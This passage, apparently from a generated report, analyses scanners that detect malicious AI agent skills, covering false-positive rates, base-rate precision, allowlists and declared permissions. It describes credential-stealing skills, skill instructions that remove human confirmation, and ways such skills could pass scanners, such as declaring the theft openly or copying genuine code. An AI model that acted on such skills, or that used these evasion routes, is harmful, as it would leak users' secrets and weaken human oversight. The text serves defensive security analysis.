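The tests in the table used different skills as well as different settings, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the threshold. The last test also gave the scanner no scripts, so its recall is a poor guide to how well it would perform on complete skills. SkillSpector, tested the same way without its model, caught none of the 839 malicious skills.

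Adding a language model to a scanner doesn't necessarily help. When Truong-Le and colleagues added a small model, Qwen3:8B, to Cisco's scanner, it caught fewer malicious skills (85%) and flagged more harmless ones (67%) than it did without the model. But *Securing the AI Agent* reports recall near 100% for Tencent's A.I.G scanner with the strongest models, on a benchmark from the same project, though false positive rates varied considerably between models.

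*MaliciousSkillBench* also shows that a detector can wrongly flag many harmless skills from unfamiliar collections. A classifier trained on the text of skills flagged 9.4% of harmless skills from the same collections as its training data. On the three collections that were not in its training data, it flagged 62.4% of harmless skills and caught 95.6% of malicious ones. SkillFortify flagged 49.9% of the harmless skills in those three collections, although the 95% confidence interval for its false alarm rate in Bhardwaj's own test had an upper limit of 1.4%. That interval accounts for chance variation among generated skills like those in Bhardwaj's test, but not for differences between them and other kinds of skills.

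### Flags that don't survive a closer look

Chen and colleagues, who studied credential leaks, used a stricter definition. They counted a leak, whether accidental or deliberate, only if a secret reached a recipient or channel that the skill neither declared nor needed.

One part of their initial search was a co-occurrence rule for prose. It looked for a credential word such as "token" and an action such as "send" or "store" within three sentences. The researchers found that a two-sentence window missed real connections and that longer windows produced coincidences. In code, they looked for credentials passed to functions that send, print or save data. Test runs and manual review then narrowed the list:

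| Stage | Skills remaining | Share of static candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Static candidates | 3,156 | 100% |
| Suspicious when run | 1,427 | 45% |
| Confirmed leaks | 520 | 16.5% |
| Malicious | 83 | 2.6% |

Each run lasted at most two minutes, so some skills that dropped out at the second stage may also leak. Of the 1,427 skills that looked suspicious when run, the reviewers cleared 907 because each used a credential in a way it declared and needed. `sun-report` would be in this group.

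In *Context Matters* (2026), Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues checked flagged skills against the GitHub repositories that contain them. They examined 2,887 skill-repository pairs in which both Cisco's scanner and a GPT-5.3 analyser had flagged the skill. A language model compared each skill with the repository's documentation and code, and the researchers also considered the repository's age, activity and popularity. Only 15 pairs (0.52%) remained suspicious.

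In the 15 cases, the skill fits its project, but the project itself looks suspicious and isn't a security tool. A malicious skill in a harmless-looking project could pass this check, so the other 99.48% of the flags were not necessarily all false alarms. The attacker in the July campaign copied the code of a genuine project, so the check might well have cleared the poisoned skills. The model also saw at most three code files per project, and no more than 100 lines of each.

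Two reviewers examined 18 of the flagged repositories by hand and judged all of them harmless. Because the sample is so small, up to about 15% of the flagged repositories could still be malicious. Even then, most of the flags would be false alarms, although two scanners had agreed on every one.

In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) studied instructions that reduce human control, such as "push without confirmation". They judged individual lines instead of whole skills, and counted a flag as correct if its line loosened human oversight. Between 13% and 29% of the flags from Cisco's scanner and SkillSpector were on lines that tighten safeguards. For example, a SkillSpector rule flagged "never overwrite silently".

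The evidence is stronger for SkillSpector than for Cisco's scanner. The published rates imply that Cisco's fixed rules flagged seven of the 400 test lines, so their 29% is two lines. SkillSpector's patterns flagged about 62 lines, 18 of which tightened safeguards. All 400 lines contained words associated with oversight, so these percentages don't apply to scanner flags in general.

Much of the problem seems fixable with a better prompt. Sanko and Tian gave their own definitions of loosening and tightening safeguards to GPT-5.4, the model they had used with both scanners. Only 4% of its flags then fell on lines that tighten safeguards.

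A small test at Workloft gives examples of false alarms. Churchill (2026), in *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete*, ran SkillSpector's patterns on the company's installed skills. The scanner marked 15 "do not install", advised caution on 23 and cleared 15. Nearly all of the 15 it rejected were official plugins from software vendors. It flagged one passage as prompt injection because the passage tells the agent to ignore instructions hidden in folder names. It also flagged an evaluation script for data exfiltration because the script reads environment variables and starts another program. Churchill says the scanner has high recall, but the test can't show this because it included no known malicious skills.

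### What happens when malicious skills are rare

Let *π* be the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate. Then

precision = *πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

In Koc and colleagues' ClawHub snapshot, the registry's own AI review had labelled 206 of 67,453 skills malicious, a base rate of 0.31%. Suppose a rule has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, and a second review keeps 95% of the true alarms and clears 90% of the false ones. These four rates are assumptions, not measurements of any scanner.

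| | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 185 | 3,362 | 5.2% | 90% |
| Rule and second review | 176 | 336 | 34% | 85.5% |

The rule produces about 18 false alarms for each true one. The second review reduces this to about two, but causes nine more attacks to be missed.

With these rates, a skill that the rule flags and the second review clears is as likely to be malicious as a skill picked at random. The flag multiplies the odds that the skill is malicious by 0.90/0.05 = 18, and the clearance multiplies them by 0.05/0.90 = 1/18, so the two cancel out. There would be no reason to keep warning users about such a skill.

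The second review must recognise the harmless skills that the first wrongly flagged. If it cleared only half of these false alarms, precision would be 9.5% instead of 34%. New evidence can help more than a second review of the same text. When Truong-Le and colleagues gave their reviewing system only the contents of each skill, it flagged 21 of 60 harmless skills and missed 26 of 80 malicious ones. When they added records from a sandbox run, it flagged 5 harmless skills and missed 17 malicious ones.

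The base rate is also uncertain. The 206 skills exclude attacks that ClawHub's review missed. Zhao and colleagues confirmed 627 malicious skills among 66,157 in an earlier snapshot of the same registry, a rate about three times as high. At that rate, the assumed rule would have 15% precision, or 62% after the second review. By mid-July, only 23 of the 627 were still identifiable in the registry's public records, so the base rate can change substantially within months.

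Precision on a test set with many malicious skills is therefore a poor guide to precision in a registry. The last column below combines each detector's measured error rates with the base rate of 206 in 67,453:

| Detector | Precision in the test | Precision at the registry's base rate |
|---|---|---|
| AgentTrap's own model review | 98% | 6.3% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues' full system | 93% | 3.0% |
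| SkillScan, on AgentTrap | 93% | 2.1% |
| Cisco's scanner, any alert | 69% | 0.5% |

These estimates may be too pessimistic, because the harmless skills in a benchmark can be harder to judge than the average skill in a registry. MalSkills had a 5% false positive rate on its benchmark. At that rate, it would have raised about 7,500 false alarms among the 150,108 registry skills it scanned, but it produced 220 unconfirmed flags, or about 0.15%, and its precision was 65%. Zhao and colleagues' tool had a false positive rate of roughly 24% on its benchmark and about 2.8% on ClawHub.

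Small tests can't show that a scanner has a low false positive rate. A scanner that flags none of 50 harmless skills could still have a false positive rate of 5.8%, which would mean about 3,900 false alarms in the ClawHub snapshot. A scanner with 90% recall would need a rate below 0.28% for at least half of its flags in that snapshot to be correct. To show with reasonable confidence that its rate is that low, it would have to be tested on about 1,100 harmless skills and flag none of them.

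### Blocking, warning and review

Whether 5% precision is good enough to block a skill depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *L* be the loss from letting a malicious skill through, *B* the loss from blocking a harmless one, and *p* the precision. Blocking a flagged skill is worthwhile when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*B*.

With the assumed rule, *L* must be at least 18 times *B*. After the second review, *L* only has to be about twice *B*. A stolen cloud credential could easily do more harm than losing 18 weather skills, so low precision alone doesn't rule out blocking. But *B* includes more than one user's inconvenience. If a registry permanently blocked 3,362 harmless skills, their publishers would lose their users, and people who needed the skills might install them from a source that doesn't check them.

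A temporary hold makes *B* much smaller. A registry can keep a new upload private while a second review runs, then publish it if the review finds nothing. This works less well for an update to a skill that people already use, because the delay may hold up an important fix.

Blocking a whole repository because one of its skills was flagged magnifies scanner errors. Holzbauer and colleagues found that 19% of the skills they checked on skills.sh had been flagged by at least one scanner, but 46% of repositories contained a flagged skill. Among repositories with more than 1,000 installs, the figure was 61%, so this policy would remove most of the popular ones.

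A warning disrupts users less than a block, but it protects only those who take it seriously. The assumed rule would trigger a warning for about one skill in 19, and about 95% of those warnings would be wrong. If users got used to dismissing warnings and ignored half of the correct ones, the rule would protect them from 45% of malicious skills instead of 90%. After the second review, only about one skill in 130 would trigger a warning, and a third of the warnings would be correct.

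A company with 53 skills can realistically send every alert to a person, and Churchill recommends doing so and advises against automatic blocking. *Demystifying Detectors* counts SkillSpector's "do not install" as a block, and on that basis Workloft would have lost 15 skills, including much of its standard toolkit. But for a registry, human review of all 3,547 of the rule's alerts would take about 590 hours at an assumed ten minutes each, compared with about 85 hours for the 512 left after the second review.

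Holzbauer and colleagues automated a second review, a repository check that cost about one cent per skill. At that rate, running it on all 3,547 alerts would cost roughly $35. The check needs a source repository, so they excluded ClawHub's skills, which lacked one.

### Allowlists and declared permissions

An allowlist of destinations can prevent false alarms on skills like `sun-report`, but it would also miss attacks that send credentials to an approved file-sharing or messaging service. Suppose that an allowlist removes 80% of the assumed rule's false alarms but also 10% of its correct alarms. Precision then rises from 5.2% to 20%, and recall falls from 90% to 81%. A narrower entry, such as one company's account on a file-sharing service instead of the whole service, would hide fewer attacks.

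The stock-analysis skill shows that the list must apply to the server the program actually connects to. A scanner that checks only the market-data service's address will approve the request and miss the proxy in between.

An allowlist of publishers would have cleared most of Workloft's 15 rejected skills, but someone else can take over a trusted name. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 marketplace entries that pointed to seven abandoned GitHub repositories whose names an attacker could register again. One of the skills had 2,032 downloads. Approving a specific version by its cryptographic hash, which changes whenever the files do, prevents an attacker from substituting other files, but the user then has to approve each update.

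Declared permissions can remove false alarms that an allowlist doesn't cover, because a scanner can treat a request as expected if the skill names the credential and its destination in advance. Chen and colleagues cleared 907 skills, which suggests that this could help a great deal, but they also required the credential use to be necessary for the skill's function. Without that condition, an attacker could get a theft past the scanner by declaring it. For example, Etteib and colleagues found a supposed deployment tool that collects `.env` files, private keys and cloud settings and uploads them to "team shared storage", and its description openly mentions the upload.

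If an honest developer forgets to declare a credential, the registry could ask for a correction before it labels the skill suspicious.

Permissions are more useful if the host program enforces them. Chen and colleagues recommend isolating skills and giving them separate access to memory and the network. If `storm-report` declared only the weather service, a sandbox could block its connection to the unknown host even if no scanner had flagged the skill. To send credentials to that host, the attacker would have to declare it in the skill's permissions, where a reviewer could see it.
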